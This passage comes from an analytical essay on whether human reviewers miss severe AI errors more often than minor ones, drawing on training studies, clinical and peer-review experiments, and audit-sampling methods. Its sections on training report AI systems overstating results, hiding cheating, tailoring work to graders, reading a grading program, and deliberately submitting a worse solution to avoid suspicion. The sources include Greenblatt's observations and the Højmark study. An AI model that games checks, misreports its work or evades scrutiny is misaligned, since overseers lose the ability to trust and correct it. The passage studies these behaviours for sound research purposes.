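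The two results are fairly consistent. When the reward came from something that couldn't see the evidence, the model learned to argue persuasively. When the evidence was available, correct answers earned more reward, and the model became more accurate. Training on approval should therefore leave the most hidden errors in work that raters judge without seeing its sources, such as a medical summary rated without the recording of the consultation.

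None of this shows that harmful errors are harder to catch than harmless ones. Wen and colleagues counted each answer only as right or wrong, which doesn't separate harmful errors from harmless ones, such as a wrong answer about a short story.

### Finished-looking work from newer models

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reported a similar gap between appearance and quality in much more capable models. He had been using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult projects, with separate copies of the model reviewing the work. He found that how good the work looked to a reviewer could correlate surprisingly poorly with actual progress, partly because runs that cheated and overstated their results looked better but accomplished less.

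The reviewers in that comparison were AI systems, so it doesn't show how often humans catch these errors. But Greenblatt describes being misled himself. He once asked a model to merge several approaches to a problem and describe how they differed. One approach scored much better than the rest because it was cheating, which the model didn't clearly point out. Greenblatt spent time merging and tuning the result before he found out. When he asked about cheating, the model immediately reported it.

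He thinks the main cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during training. He tentatively guesses that training rewarded models for skipping parts of a task where they might fail visibly, and for not mentioning the omission. If so, training can lead a model to leave out a feature it would otherwise have built badly, and a reviewer who would have noticed the broken feature now has to notice that it's missing.

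However, many of these errors were easy to find. Models that had left work unfinished usually admitted it when he asked whether they had completed the instructions, and reviewers did better when he told them what kind of cheating to look for. The graders in training had presumably never asked, so the errors that survive training may be ones that those graders missed but a later reviewer could catch by asking.

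Greenblatt cautions that he uses AI in unusual ways that make these problems more common and more visible. An AI laboratory employee who sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned" replied to the Redwood Research post, accepting the observations and concluding that the problem was more common than they had thought. But they attributed it to habits learned in training rather than to a strategy of deceiving people. They found this less worrying because such habits are easier to detect and measure, and less likely to cause harm beyond making the AI less useful.

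Greenblatt agreed with the laboratory employee on much of this, and both think that doing badly on alignment research could itself be dangerous. They differ more on how reassuring the absence of deliberate scheming is. Greenblatt had put the chance of scheming in models at this level at about 2%, so not seeing it changed his mind only a little. A second respondent agreed with the laboratory employee that the problem is observable and said developers are making progress on it, but more slowly than people are putting AI to work in higher-stakes settings.

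The exchange also bears on whether developers train away the errors that people catch. Greenblatt says he was wrong to expect that companies would not release models that obviously cheat. He had thought this would be easy to fix. Another commenter found that Opus 4.7, released a few days after the post, was better at finishing whole tasks. Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks of similar relative difficulty. He thought similar problems would very likely persist on tasks where even experts often disagree about the answer.

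That forecast matches the selection argument. Customers complain about failures they can identify, so companies have a commercial reason to fix those first. But complaints may work differently from raters' approval because, as with logs of past errors, a missed error is more likely to come to light if it hurts somebody. If developers train on these complaints, they will remove some harmful errors that raters missed, and the remaining harmful errors would be easier to catch relative to the harmless ones.

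### Models that side with their grader

So far, training has selected for errors that a particular set of raters misses. A model that forms beliefs about its grader and acts on them could get more errors past it, because the model wouldn't need to discover everything the grader misses by trial and error.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), tested whether reinforcement learning produces models that aim for a high score rather than for what their developers intend. The two kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so the researchers gave models false beliefs that put the two aims in conflict. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and a second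 copy on documents with these preferences reversed. If the first copy then favours finishing the task more than the second does, the model is following the grader's preference over that of OpenAI's leaders.

They tried this on snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but it could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise.

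| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late snapshot could behave honestly, but whether it did depended heavily on what it predicted would score well. The trend also appeared for harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly followed the grader's preference as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied between tests. The model's preferences between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed comparatively little.

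Training a model to cheat seems to make it shift further towards the grader's preference. Højmark and colleagues also compared an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version that others had trained to cheat on tests for reward. The average shift was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the cheating version.

If a model tailors its work to the grader, heavy penalties for harmful errors would still reduce those errors in training and in tests that resemble it. The penalties might do much less in actual use, when the model believes that nobody is checking for such errors or that the reviewer cares mainly about a finished product. In the selection model above, by contrast, an error that training removes stays removed.

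This is an inference from the experiment, which didn't measure whether people catch the resulting errors. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, mostly coding. The o3 snapshots aren't the model OpenAI released. The grader in their documents was an automated program, so a model could have learned to score well with it without learning anything about what people overlook.

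### When a program checks the answer

Developers also train models with rewards based on checks a program can run, such as whether code passes its tests or a proof is valid. In principle, a wrong answer then loses reward even if it would convince a human reviewer.

In the earlier example, suppose a program catches 80% of both types of error. After three rounds of training, only 0.008 units of each type are left. People would still catch 80% of one type and 20% of the other, so their overall catch rate stays at 50% and they miss 0.008 of the remaining 0.016 units. Training has removed nearly all the errors without making the rest harder to catch.

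When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for answers that were actually correct, accuracy improved, and the models misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

A sound checking program could even reverse the correlation. Suppose developers run it for three rounds on harmful errors only, and leave harmless errors to one round of human rating. Reviewers would then catch 50% of the remaining harmful errors and 32% of the harmless ones, so harmful errors would be easier to catch. Whether training makes harmful errors harder for people to see depends on both how heavily raters punish them and who or what removes them.

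Training with an automatic check that has the same gaps as a human reviewer selects for the same errors. In their main experiment, Wen and colleagues used an automatic programming reward that gave a program full marks if it passed the two simplest tests for its puzzle. They chose this reward to imitate people, who in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The model learned to pass tests of that kind while failing harder ones.

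Some models also look for how their work will be graded. Højmark and colleagues describe an o3 snapshot that found the grading program in its workspace and added irrelevant code because the program tested for it. They also cite Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model, which gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A stricter test wouldn't have prevented this, because the model already had the answers.

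Even a reliable automated check covers only part of most jobs. A program can compare the dose in a medical note with the prescription, but it can't easily check whether the doctor should have worried about a vague pain. Training on checkable rewards will reduce errors like a wrong dose, but may leave errors of judgment to training on human approval.

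## What studies that measure both severity and detection show

Training, rarity and appearance can each make severe errors harder or easier to catch. Measuring the overall effect requires studies that record both how serious each error was and whether reviewers caught it. Only a few studies do, and most of them grade severity crudely.

### Four errors in replies to patients

In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested physicians on AI drafts that contained both factual slips and failures of clinical judgement. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington read 18 messages from patients, each with an AI-drafted reply. They edited the replies as they saw fit and then "sent" them. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient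 portal messages* lists:

- a misspelled drug name
- out-of-date advice about COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error. The average miss rate was 66.6%, just above the 65% that would result if exactly 13 had missed every error, so the errors could not have differed much in how hard they were to catch. Only five physicians flagged the ketoacidosis, so about 15 missed it, and the number who missed each of the other three errors must have been close to 13.

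Physicians therefore overlooked a child's life-threatening illness about as often as a misspelled drug name. This only weakly supports the view that there is no general rule. With 20 physicians, the study could easily have missed a real gap of 20 percentage points. Biro and colleagues also chose errors that mattered (even the misspelling could have led to a patient getting the wrong drug), so there was no harmless error to compare with the dangerous ones.

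At least 65% of the physicians missed the error in each faulty draft, but only 35% to 45% sent the draft without any edits. So at least a fifth edited each faulty draft and left the error in, which means that approving drafts unread doesn't explain all the misses. Only one physician corrected all four faulty drafts. In a survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

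### Larger errors in scores for teaching videos

*EduPanel* included more errors and varied their size. Twelve experts first scored teaching videos on their own, then saw an AI system's scores on the same 1-to-5 scale. The researchers had planted 26 wrong scores, each at least two points away from the AI's original score. The experts caught more of the larger errors.

| Size of the planted error | Catch rate | Size multiplied by miss rate |
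|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% | 1.42 |
| 3 points | 41% | 1.77 |
| 4 points | 55% | 1.80 |

If scores further from the truth do more harm, these results support the view that severe errors are easier to catch. But the last column, the residual harm per error if harm is proportional to size, still rises slightly, because the experts' higher detection rate for large errors didn't fully offset the extra harm. If harm grew with the square of the size, a four-point error would leave about two and a half times as much residual harm as a two-point error, even though experts caught four-point errors nearly twice as often.

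Experts also caught more of the scores that were too generous (51%) than of those that were too harsh (40%). Whether this supports the hypothesis depends on which errors do more harm. A school choosing videos for its pupils should worry more about generous scores, because they could put a bad lesson in front of a class. In that case, the catch rates would suggest that severe errors are easier to catch. They would suggest the opposite for a teacher whose work is being assessed, who has more to fear from harsh scores.

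Experts often recognised a wrong AI score without changing their own, but those whose first rating was already right had no reason to change it. More troubling, 17% of the revisions they made in response to planted errors moved towards the wrong score. Reluctance to revise would have done much more damage if the AI's score had stood unless someone changed it, as a draft letter does.

### Invented treatment and misleading predictions

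*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found only one invented detail in the drafts it audited, a splint and dressing that five of six physicians removed. One error can't show whether severity and detection are correlated. The audit didn't check whether the physicians restored items the drafts had omitted. It treated those omissions as minor because handwritten notes often had the same gaps, but busy doctors can leave out something important, so how often they omit an item is a poor measure of the harm.

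The study shows that review can make a draft worse. Three other emergency physicians, who didn't know how each note had been produced, rated the unedited drafts slightly higher than the edited versions for correctness (4.45 against 4.38 out of 5) and completeness (4.34 against 4.23). The median time to produce a note fell from 69.5 seconds by hand to 32 seconds with a draft. Estimates of the harm that remains after review will leave out any errors the reviewer adds if they count only the AI's original errors.

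*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment that measured how far a wrong AI prediction shifted people's own judgement. In it, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each assessed ten past intensive care cases, rating their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. Depending on the case, they had no AI help, a predicted percentage risk of an emergency, AI notes highlighting relevant vital signs, or both the prediction and the notes. Good performance meant high concern for patients heading for an emergency and low concern for the rest.

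Compared with working alone, participants did 53–67% better with the most accurate AI predictions and 96–120% worse with the most misleading ones. If the score was the gap in concern between patients in danger and patients who were safe, a fall of more than 100% means that participants worried more about the safe patients. Without AI, nurses easily handled some of the cases that had misleading predictions. Morey and colleagues add that participants didn't reliably recognise wrong predictions, and that lack of effort doesn't explain this.

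This counts against the idea that people will notice a mistake if it is big enough. It doesn't show that bigger mistakes are harder to detect, because a more misleading prediction does more damage even when people trust every prediction equally. Suppose a nurse's own rating would be 8, and she gives it 60% of the weight and the AI's prediction 40%. A prediction equivalent to a 6 lowers her rating to 7.2, while one equivalent to a 1 lowers it to 5.2. The second error does 3.5 times as much damage, although she trusted both predictions equally. The result would support the hypothesis only if nurses gave more weight to the worst predictions than to the milder ones.

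Falsely reassuring a nurse about a patient in danger could be fatal, whereas a false warning mostly wastes her time. Participants made both mistakes, and a score that combines them can't show which one they were better at avoiding.

### Major and minor errors in scientific papers

Studies of peer review have much larger samples, although the errors are in human work. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, planted nine major and five minor errors of method in each of three papers and sent the same papers to 607 reviewers from the BMJ, a general medical journal. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30%. Short training courses made little difference.

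Reviewers varied a great deal in how many major errors they found. On the first paper, the standard deviation was 1.9 errors, so a reviewer one standard deviation above the average found four or five, and a reviewer one below found one or none. Reviewers found biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments, more often than any other major error. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't. Reviewers were particularly bad at spotting major errors involving a study's context.

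All nine errors counted as major, yet reviewers found some much more easily than others, as one would expect if detection depends more on the kind of error than on its severity. Trained reviewers know to check how a trial report says patients were assigned, but they cannot learn from the report alone that earlier research makes its question pointless.

In a 1998 experiment, Baxt and colleagues planted ten major and thirteen minor errors in a fictitious paper and sent it to reviewers for Annals of Emergency Medicine. Of the 203 people who returned a review, 199 recommended what to do with the paper.

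| Recommendation | Reviewers | Major errors found | Minor errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 117 | 39.1% | 25.2% |
| Revise | 67 | 29.6% | 22.0% |
| Accept | 15 | 17.3% | 11.8% |

All three groups caught a larger share of the major errors than of the minor ones. On average, the 199 reviewers caught about 34% of major errors and 23% of minor ones. This result is the clearest support for the view that severe errors are easier to catch.

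However, the labels may not match potential harm. They seem to grade how badly an error undermines the paper's conclusions. Spencer (2013), in *The problem with peer review in scientific publishing*, describes major errors such as unscientific methods and blatantly wrong analyses, and minor ones such as invented references, incorrect statistics and a failure to observe or report negative effects on the participants. A doctor who prescribed the treatment without knowing its side effects could injure patients, so at least this last "minor" error might have been more dangerous than some of the "major" ones.

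The experiment counted only the errors that peer reviewers reported, so it may understate how visible the minor ones were. A reviewer who is about to reject a paper for its hopeless design might notice an invented reference and not mention it. This matters less for estimating the harm that remains after review, because an error that a reviewer notices but doesn't mention will probably stay in the paper.

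### Comparing errors before and after review

Auditors can also measure the correlation without planting errors. They grade every error they find in a set of drafts and in the reviewed versions, then compare the share of errors that are severe. If the share is higher after review, reviewers have removed a smaller proportion of the severe errors than of the others.

The comparison gives a number as well as a direction. Let $p$ be the severe share before review and $p'$ the share afterwards, and let $m_S$ and $m_O$ be the miss rates for severe errors and for all others. If the drafts contain $S$ severe errors and $O$ others, then $m_S S$ and $m_O O$ of them escape. Dividing one by the other gives

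$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{m_S}{m_O}$$

so the change in the odds is the ratio of the two miss rates. A ratio above 1 means severe errors are harder to catch, and a ratio below 1 means they are easier. In Baxt and colleagues' fictitious paper, major errors made up 43% of the total at the start and about 40% of what an average reviewer left behind. The ratio is about 0.85, which matches the miss rates of 66% and 77%.

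Because auditors search for errors, this method includes harmless ones that nobody caught, which a log of incidents would leave out. But the auditors need something to check the notes against, such as a recording, and they have to be equally good at finding errors in rough drafts and in polished text. If reviewers add errors of their own, the ratio will count those along with the errors they missed.

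*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and other healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Another study in the review shows how serious such errors can be. An instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day was recorded as at least ten minutes.

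The large fall from 63.6% to 7.8% doesn't by itself show whether severe errors are harder to catch, because that also depends on how many trivial errors reviewers caught. If review reduces 1,000 errors, 60 of them severe, to 40 errors, four of them severe, it has removed 93% of the severe errors. But the severe share has risen from 6% to 10%, because review removed 96% of the other errors.

The percentages appear to be the shares of notes with at least one clinically significant error in Zhou and colleagues' 2018 study of 217 notes that doctors had dictated. A professional transcriptionist corrected each note, and then the doctor revised and signed it. The study also gives the share of errors that were clinically significant at each stage, which the test requires. The last column below uses the formula to compare each version with the one before.

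| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant share of errors | Miss rate for significant errors divided by miss rate for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech-recognition output | 7.4 | 5.7% | |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 8.9% | 1.6 |
| Signed by the doctor | 0.3 | 6.4% | 0.7 |

The transcriptionists were about 1.6 times as likely to miss a clinically significant error as any other, which fits the hypothesis. The doctors were less likely to miss the clinically significant errors. Over both stages, these errors were 1.1 times as likely to be missed as the others, so severity made little difference, and about 95% of the errors of either kind were gone by the time the doctor signed.

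This may be because a transcriptionist can hear that a sentence is garbled but has no reason to question a plausible dose, while the doctor knows the patient and doesn't much care about a missing comma. If so, whether severe errors are harder to catch depends partly on who is checking. The evidence for the second stage is thin, though, because only about 17 signed notes still contained a clinically significant error, and a handful more would have removed the apparent advantage. Speech recognition also makes different mistakes from a language model. It often mistakes one word for another but seldom produces a fluent paragraph about something nobody said.

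Records of what doctors change in AI drafts could provide similar evidence cheaply. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation* reports that clinicians frequently correct details that can alter the meaning of a note, such as names, doses and features of tests. Clinicians therefore catch some consequential errors, but the edits alone don't show how many they miss. An auditor could grade the severity of both the corrected errors and those left in the signed notes, combine them to reconstruct the original mix, and then calculate the ratio.

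### AI judges and missing facts

Researchers can test AI checkers on far more errors than a doctor would have time to review. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of clean and faulty notes from 117 consultations for their August 2026 study of AI judges and omissions. To create an omission, they listed the facts established in the conversation and removed one from the note. A panel of AI models then checked that the fact was gone and that the note still read naturally.

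Two AI models from different families graded each fact as critical, supporting or peripheral according to a written rubric, and the lower grade counted if they disagreed. The rubric seems to have made the models agree much more often. Two models that graded without it had a Cohen's kappa of 0.177, barely better than chance, compared with 0.662 for the pair that used it. The two figures involve different models and partly different facts, so the rubric may not account for the whole improvement. An independent clinician later used the same rubric on 12 findings from a companion audit, matching nine of the grades and differing by one grade on the other three.

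The best single-prompt AI judge was better at detecting critical omissions than peripheral ones. It scored the faulty note below its clean version at a rate of 0.683 when the missing fact was critical and 0.568 when it was peripheral, where 0.5 is chance. But the benchmark has 151 critical omissions and only 39 peripheral ones. If both scores cover all of these pairs and the pairs are independent, the difference of 0.115 has a standard error of about 0.09, so it could be due to chance.

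Leftover traces of the deleted facts probably don't explain the difference. Doctors often state an important fact twice, so deleting it from one part of a note can leave it in another. That happened with 22 of the critical omissions (15%) and two of the peripheral ones (5%). Even the best detection methods in the study missed omissions of this kind, so the restatements should have made the critical omissions harder for the judge to catch.

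The advantage may also be of little practical use. Scoring a faulty note below its twin requires two versions, and a hospital has only one draft. On single notes, none of the eight original judge designs flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than perfect notes. When a single prompt told the judge to list the transcript's facts and then look for each one in the note, it caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2% of the clean ones. A longer process that checked each fact separately caught 24.6%, with false alarms on 2.7%. Both methods have a $d'$ of about 1.2, so they differ mainly in how readily they flag a note.

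Fox and colleagues point out that physicians don't seem to share AI judges' particular trouble with omissions, so how well an AI judge catches errors at each severity level is a poor guide to which errors a doctor will miss.

### How much a few planted errors can show

A study can have hundreds of reviewers and still include very few errors. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' study had 80 chances in total to catch an error, but there were only four different errors, with 20 chances to catch each. Adding more physicians would have shown more precisely how often those four errors are caught, but little about how often severe errors are caught in general.

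The same problem weakens the result from Baxt and colleagues. Biased randomisation was much easier to find than the average major error, so it seems reasonable to assume that the catch rates of individual errors vary within each category with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Picking ten major and thirteen minor errors at random would then produce a gap between the categories with a standard deviation of about 8 points, even if severity had no effect and the number of reviewers were unlimited. The actual gap was 11 points. Researchers would need roughly 63 errors of each severity to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points at the usual 5% significance level.

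Researchers don't pick errors at random, either. *EduPanel* began with 34 altered scores and dropped eight because the experts' consensus was unclear or because spotting the error took knowledge from outside the video. This was sensible, since it would otherwise be unclear what counted as a catch, but it also removed the errors that experts were most likely to miss. One video contained a real mistake of this kind, placing DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation, and one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

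Researchers also choose how often planted errors occur. Ten of the 23 errors in Baxt and colleagues' paper were major, and four of the 18 replies in Biro and colleagues' experiment contained a significant error. These experiments can show whether severe errors are harder to recognise at those frequencies, but they leave out most of any extra difficulty caused by rarity.

Grading severity after reviewers have been tested can also bias the results. A rater who knows that 15 of 20 doctors missed an error might rate it as less severe because it seems subtle and excusable, or as more severe because it got through. Either reaction would create a link between severity and detection that wasn't in the errors themselves.

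## Choosing which AI outputs people should review

Most organisations can't have people check every AI output carefully. They have to choose some to review and then decide what to conclude about the rest.

### What a clean random sample can show

In a simple random sample, every output has the same chance of selection. Suppose a hospital reviews 3,000 randomly chosen AI-drafted notes and finds no severe error. The other notes could still contain severe errors, but such errors can't be very common.

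Let $p$ be the share of notes with a severe error. If reviewers catch every error, the chance of finding none in $n$ notes is $(1-p)^n$. It falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three and use $3/n$ as a 95% upper bound on $p$. For 3,000 notes, the bound is 0.1%.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for drug trials in which nobody reported a side effect, but it also tells researchers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked. If reviewers catch only a share $d$ of severe errors, each note produces a finding with probability $pd$ instead of $p$. The bound becomes

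$$p \le \frac{3}{nd}$$

Vets use the same reasoning to argue that a region's cattle are free from an infection, even though their test can miss infected animals. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) gives the chance of detecting at least one case as $1-(1-pd)^n$. Setting this to 95% leads to the bound above.

If the hospital's reviewers catch a quarter of severe errors, the bound is 0.4%, four times what the usual rule gives. At that error rate, the 3,000 notes would contain about 12 severe errors on average and the reviewers would catch about three, so they would find none about 5% of the time.

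A catch rate of 25% is realistic for some errors. In *Development and validation of a checklist*, physicists reviewed computer-generated radiotherapy plans. They caught 25% of errors in plan normalisation, which make the dose too high or too low, and 75% when they used a checklist designed for the task.

The hospital needs the catch rate for severe errors in particular, because reviewers who catch 70% of all errors might catch only 25% of the severe ones, as in the hypothetical set of 100 errors at the start. In that case, using 70% in the formula would give a bound of 0.14% instead of 0.4%.

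The hospital can't estimate the catch rate from the sample alone. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, show that one inspector's counts aren't enough to estimate both how many defects there are and what share of them the inspector finds. Ten errors found in 1,000 notes could mean that 1% of notes have an error and the reviewer caught them all, or that 4% do and the reviewer caught a quarter. The hospital has to measure $d$ some other way, for instance by planting errors.

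Correcting for missed errors can change an estimate a lot. The US tax authority audits a sample of returns to estimate how much income people fail to report, then adjusts that estimate for what its examiners miss. According to GAO, the US government's audit office, the adjustment raised the estimate of tax that individuals underreported from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. By that estimate, the examiners had found only about half of the underreported tax, and the authority hadn't analysed why they missed the rest.

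The bound also assumes that errors occur independently. If the hospital takes 30 notes from each of 100 clinics, notes from the same clinic may have related errors because they share a template or a noisy microphone. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* adjusts for this with a design effect, $1+(b-1)\rho$, where $b$ is the number of items from each group and $\rho$ measures how alike items in the same group are. With $\rho$ at 0.05, the design effect is 2.45, so 3,000 notes provide about as much information as 1,200 independent ones. At a catch rate of 25%, the bound rises to roughly 1%.

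### Sampling in proportion to stakes

Reviewers who check a simple random sample spend most of their time on routine outputs, because most outputs are routine. Auditors have a similar problem with company accounts, where a few large invoices may matter more than thousands of small ones. One solution is monetary unit sampling, which gives every dollar, instead of every invoice, an equal chance of selection. A $10,000 invoice is then ten times as likely to be selected as a $1,000 one.

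GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026) describes how auditors project the errors they find onto the whole population. Suppose they select one dollar in every $10,000 and find that a $2,000 invoice should have been for $1,000. Half of the invoiced amount is error, so they add half of the $10,000 interval, or $5,000, to their estimate of the total error. A $2,000 invoice had a one-in-five chance of selection, so each such $1,000 error in the sample represents about five in the accounts. Auditors examine every invoice larger than the interval, so they count errors in those invoices only once.

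The same method works for AI outputs if someone first gives each output a stakes score for the harm an error in it could do. In an invented example, a hospital has 9,000 routine notes with a score of 1 and 1,000 high-stakes notes with a score of 50, so the scores add up to 59,000 units. Selecting one unit in every 100 gives a sample of 590 notes. About 500 of these are high-stakes, compared with about 59 in a simple random sample of the same size.

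| | Routine notes | High-stakes notes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of selection | 1% | 50% |
| Notes reviewed | 90 | 500 |
| Errors found | 3 | 10 |
| Estimated errors, if reviewers catch all of them | 300 | 20 |
| Catch rate | 75% | 25% |
| Estimated errors, corrected for misses | 400 | 80 |

The hospital can estimate the number of errors in all 10,000 notes by dividing the errors found by the chance of selection. Without this weighting, it would conclude that 2.2% of notes have an error, rather than 3.2%, and that most errors are in high-stakes notes, rather than routine ones. Correcting for missed errors raises the estimate from 3.2% to 4.8%. If the harm from each error equals its note's stakes score, this correction also raises the high-stakes notes' share of the harm from 77% to 91%.

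The estimate for routine notes is uncertain because each error found there counts as 100 before the correction, so finding one more or one fewer would change the estimate by a third. A hospital that cares about routine notes should review more of them than their stakes alone would justify.

Under GAO's conditions for using monetary unit sampling, auditors must know the amount of each item beforehand, and an item mustn't be wrong by more than its recorded amount. An AI output can break the second condition, which weakens the comparison. The summary of the London man's hospital visit for tonsillitis should have been low-stakes, but the AI tool added heart disease, diabetes and a list of drugs. Stakes scores should therefore reflect what a wrong version of the output could lead someone to do.

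Selecting sentences from an AI scribe's notes for review would never turn up an allergy that the scribe had left out. To find omissions, reviewers need to start from a different source. GAO tells auditors to check that recorded sales are genuine by starting from the accounts and looking for supporting documents. To check that no sales are missing, auditors should start from an independent source, such as a shipment log, and trace each shipment to the accounts. A hospital could likewise select allergies and diagnoses from recordings of consultations and check whether each one appears in the note.

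### Reviewing what an automated screen flags

Many organisations would prefer to have software screen every output and send only the suspicious ones to a person. This can remove many more errors for the same reviewing effort. In another invented example, 100 of 10,000 outputs contain a severe error. The software flags 300 outputs, including 60 of those 100, and reviewers catch half of the severe errors they are shown.

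| | 300 flagged outputs | 300 random outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with a severe error | 60 | 3 |
| Prevalence | 20% | 1% |
| Severe errors caught | 30 | 1.5 |

The real advantage may be larger, because people tend to catch a bigger share of errors when errors are common. But 40 faulty outputs are among the 9,700 that the screen didn't flag. No person reviews those 9,700, so the reviewers' results can't be used to estimate how many errors they contain. Similarly, according to GAO's manual, when auditors pick items because they look risky, the results apply only to those items, and projecting them to the rest is incorrect.

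The organisation therefore also needs a fairly large random sample of unflagged outputs. Suppose reviewers catch half of the severe errors they see. If they check 300 unflagged outputs and find no severe errors, the upper bound on the severe error rate is 2%, or up to 194 of the 9,700 outputs. Checking 1,200 would lower the bound to 0.5%.

Random review can also find harmful errors directly. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research, summarises a 2008 study by Raab, Grzybicki and others in which pathologists gave some cases a second review. Follow-up showed that the patient was harmed in 11 of the randomly reviewed cases, and that the harm was moderate in two of them.

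How well flagging works for severe errors depends on which errors the screen misses. If it misses the same ones people do, the unflagged outputs will contain most of the errors that people would overlook. The random sample then needs a more thorough check than the flagged outputs get, because a quick read would probably miss those errors too.

An organisation can combine the methods. Under GAO's manual, auditors can examine every inventory item above, say, $10 million, take a random sample of the rest, and add the results together. For AI outputs, people could review every output above a certain level of stakes, every output the screen flags, and a random sample of the rest.

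### What each arrangement costs

Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated several of these arrangements for SNAP, the US programme that helps low-income households buy food. From October 2027, states will have to pay part of the cost of benefits if their overpayments and underpayments together reach 6% of the benefits they issue. States can reduce errors by having an experienced worker check a case before any money is issued. The errors in the simulation come from agencies' decisions rather than AI outputs, but choosing what to review is much the same problem.

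The simulation compared three ways of choosing what people review. In risk-based review, a statistical model ranks cases by how likely they are to contain an error, and reviewers search selected parts, such as earned income, of the riskiest cases. In AI-based review, a language model reads every file and flags specific discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a payslip. In combined review, reviewers first check the flags, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search cases without flags.

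| Method | Jurisdictions brought below 6%, of the 27 that started at or above it |
|---|---|
| Risk-based review | 25 |
| AI-based review | 19 |
| Combined review | 26 |

Where both risk-based and combined review reached the target, risk-based review took about seven times as much reviewer time at the median. This difference depends partly on Chohlas-Wood's assumptions. One is that a reviewer takes ten minutes to search one part of a case without a flag and has a 50% chance of correcting the errors there. If one case in ten had an error in that part, searching would take 200 minutes per corrected case. Checking a flag is assumed to take five minutes. If 80% of flags are real and the reviewer corrects 80% of the real ones, as Chohlas-Wood also assumes, each corrected error takes about eight minutes.

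Better risk scores didn't remove the difference. Even when the ranking showed exactly which cases had an error, risk-based review still cost three times as much at the median, because reviewers had to find the error within the case. Raising the success rate of ordinary searches from 50% to 80% reduced the ratio to 2.8 and brought all 27 jurisdictions below 6%.

In California, AI-based review reached the target with about a tenth of the staff time that risk-based review needed. In Massachusetts, it ran out of errors to find before reaching the target, because a language model can't flag income from a job that the applicant never mentioned. Between 14 and 27 jurisdictions reached the target with AI flags alone, depending on which kinds of error Chohlas-Wood assumed the AI could detect.

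In combined review, reviewers checked only the flag once a case had one. This was one reason the District of Columbia missed the target, removing 55% of its error dollars when it needed to remove 57%. Letting reviewers also search the rest of a flagged case brought all 27 jurisdictions below 6%, but usually at a higher cost. Similarly, a reviewer who checks only the highlighted sentence in an AI-written note could miss a worse error in the next paragraph.

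Nobody has yet tested whether AI can flag these errors as reliably as the simulation assumes. The costs exclude building the system. They are also based on the scope of search that turned out best for each budget, which a real agency couldn't know beforehand. The measure of harm is dollars paid wrongly, so larger errors count for more, but underpaying a poor family by $200 counts the same as overpaying it by $200.

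This analysis also depended on random review. Every month, states draw a random sample of households, and auditors re-examine the files and interview people again. Chohlas-Wood used these records to train the risk model and to work out which errors each method would miss. An agency that had reviewed only flagged cases would have had no record of the income that applicants didn't report.

### When two reviewers give false comfort

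Having two people review the same outputs independently seems to be a way to estimate how many errors remain. The method, called capture–recapture, comes from ecology. Biologists catch some fish, mark them, release them and later catch some more. If most of the second catch are marked, there probably aren't many other fish in the lake.

Software engineers have used it for decades. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) traces this use to Eick and others, who treated the defects that each inspector found as a catch. If the reviewers find $n_1$ and $n_2$ errors, and $m$ of these are the same, the estimated total is

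$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

The formula works if every error is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that 80 of 100 errors are easy to find and 20 are hard, and that each reviewer has a 90% chance of catching any easy error and a 10% chance of catching any hard one.

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
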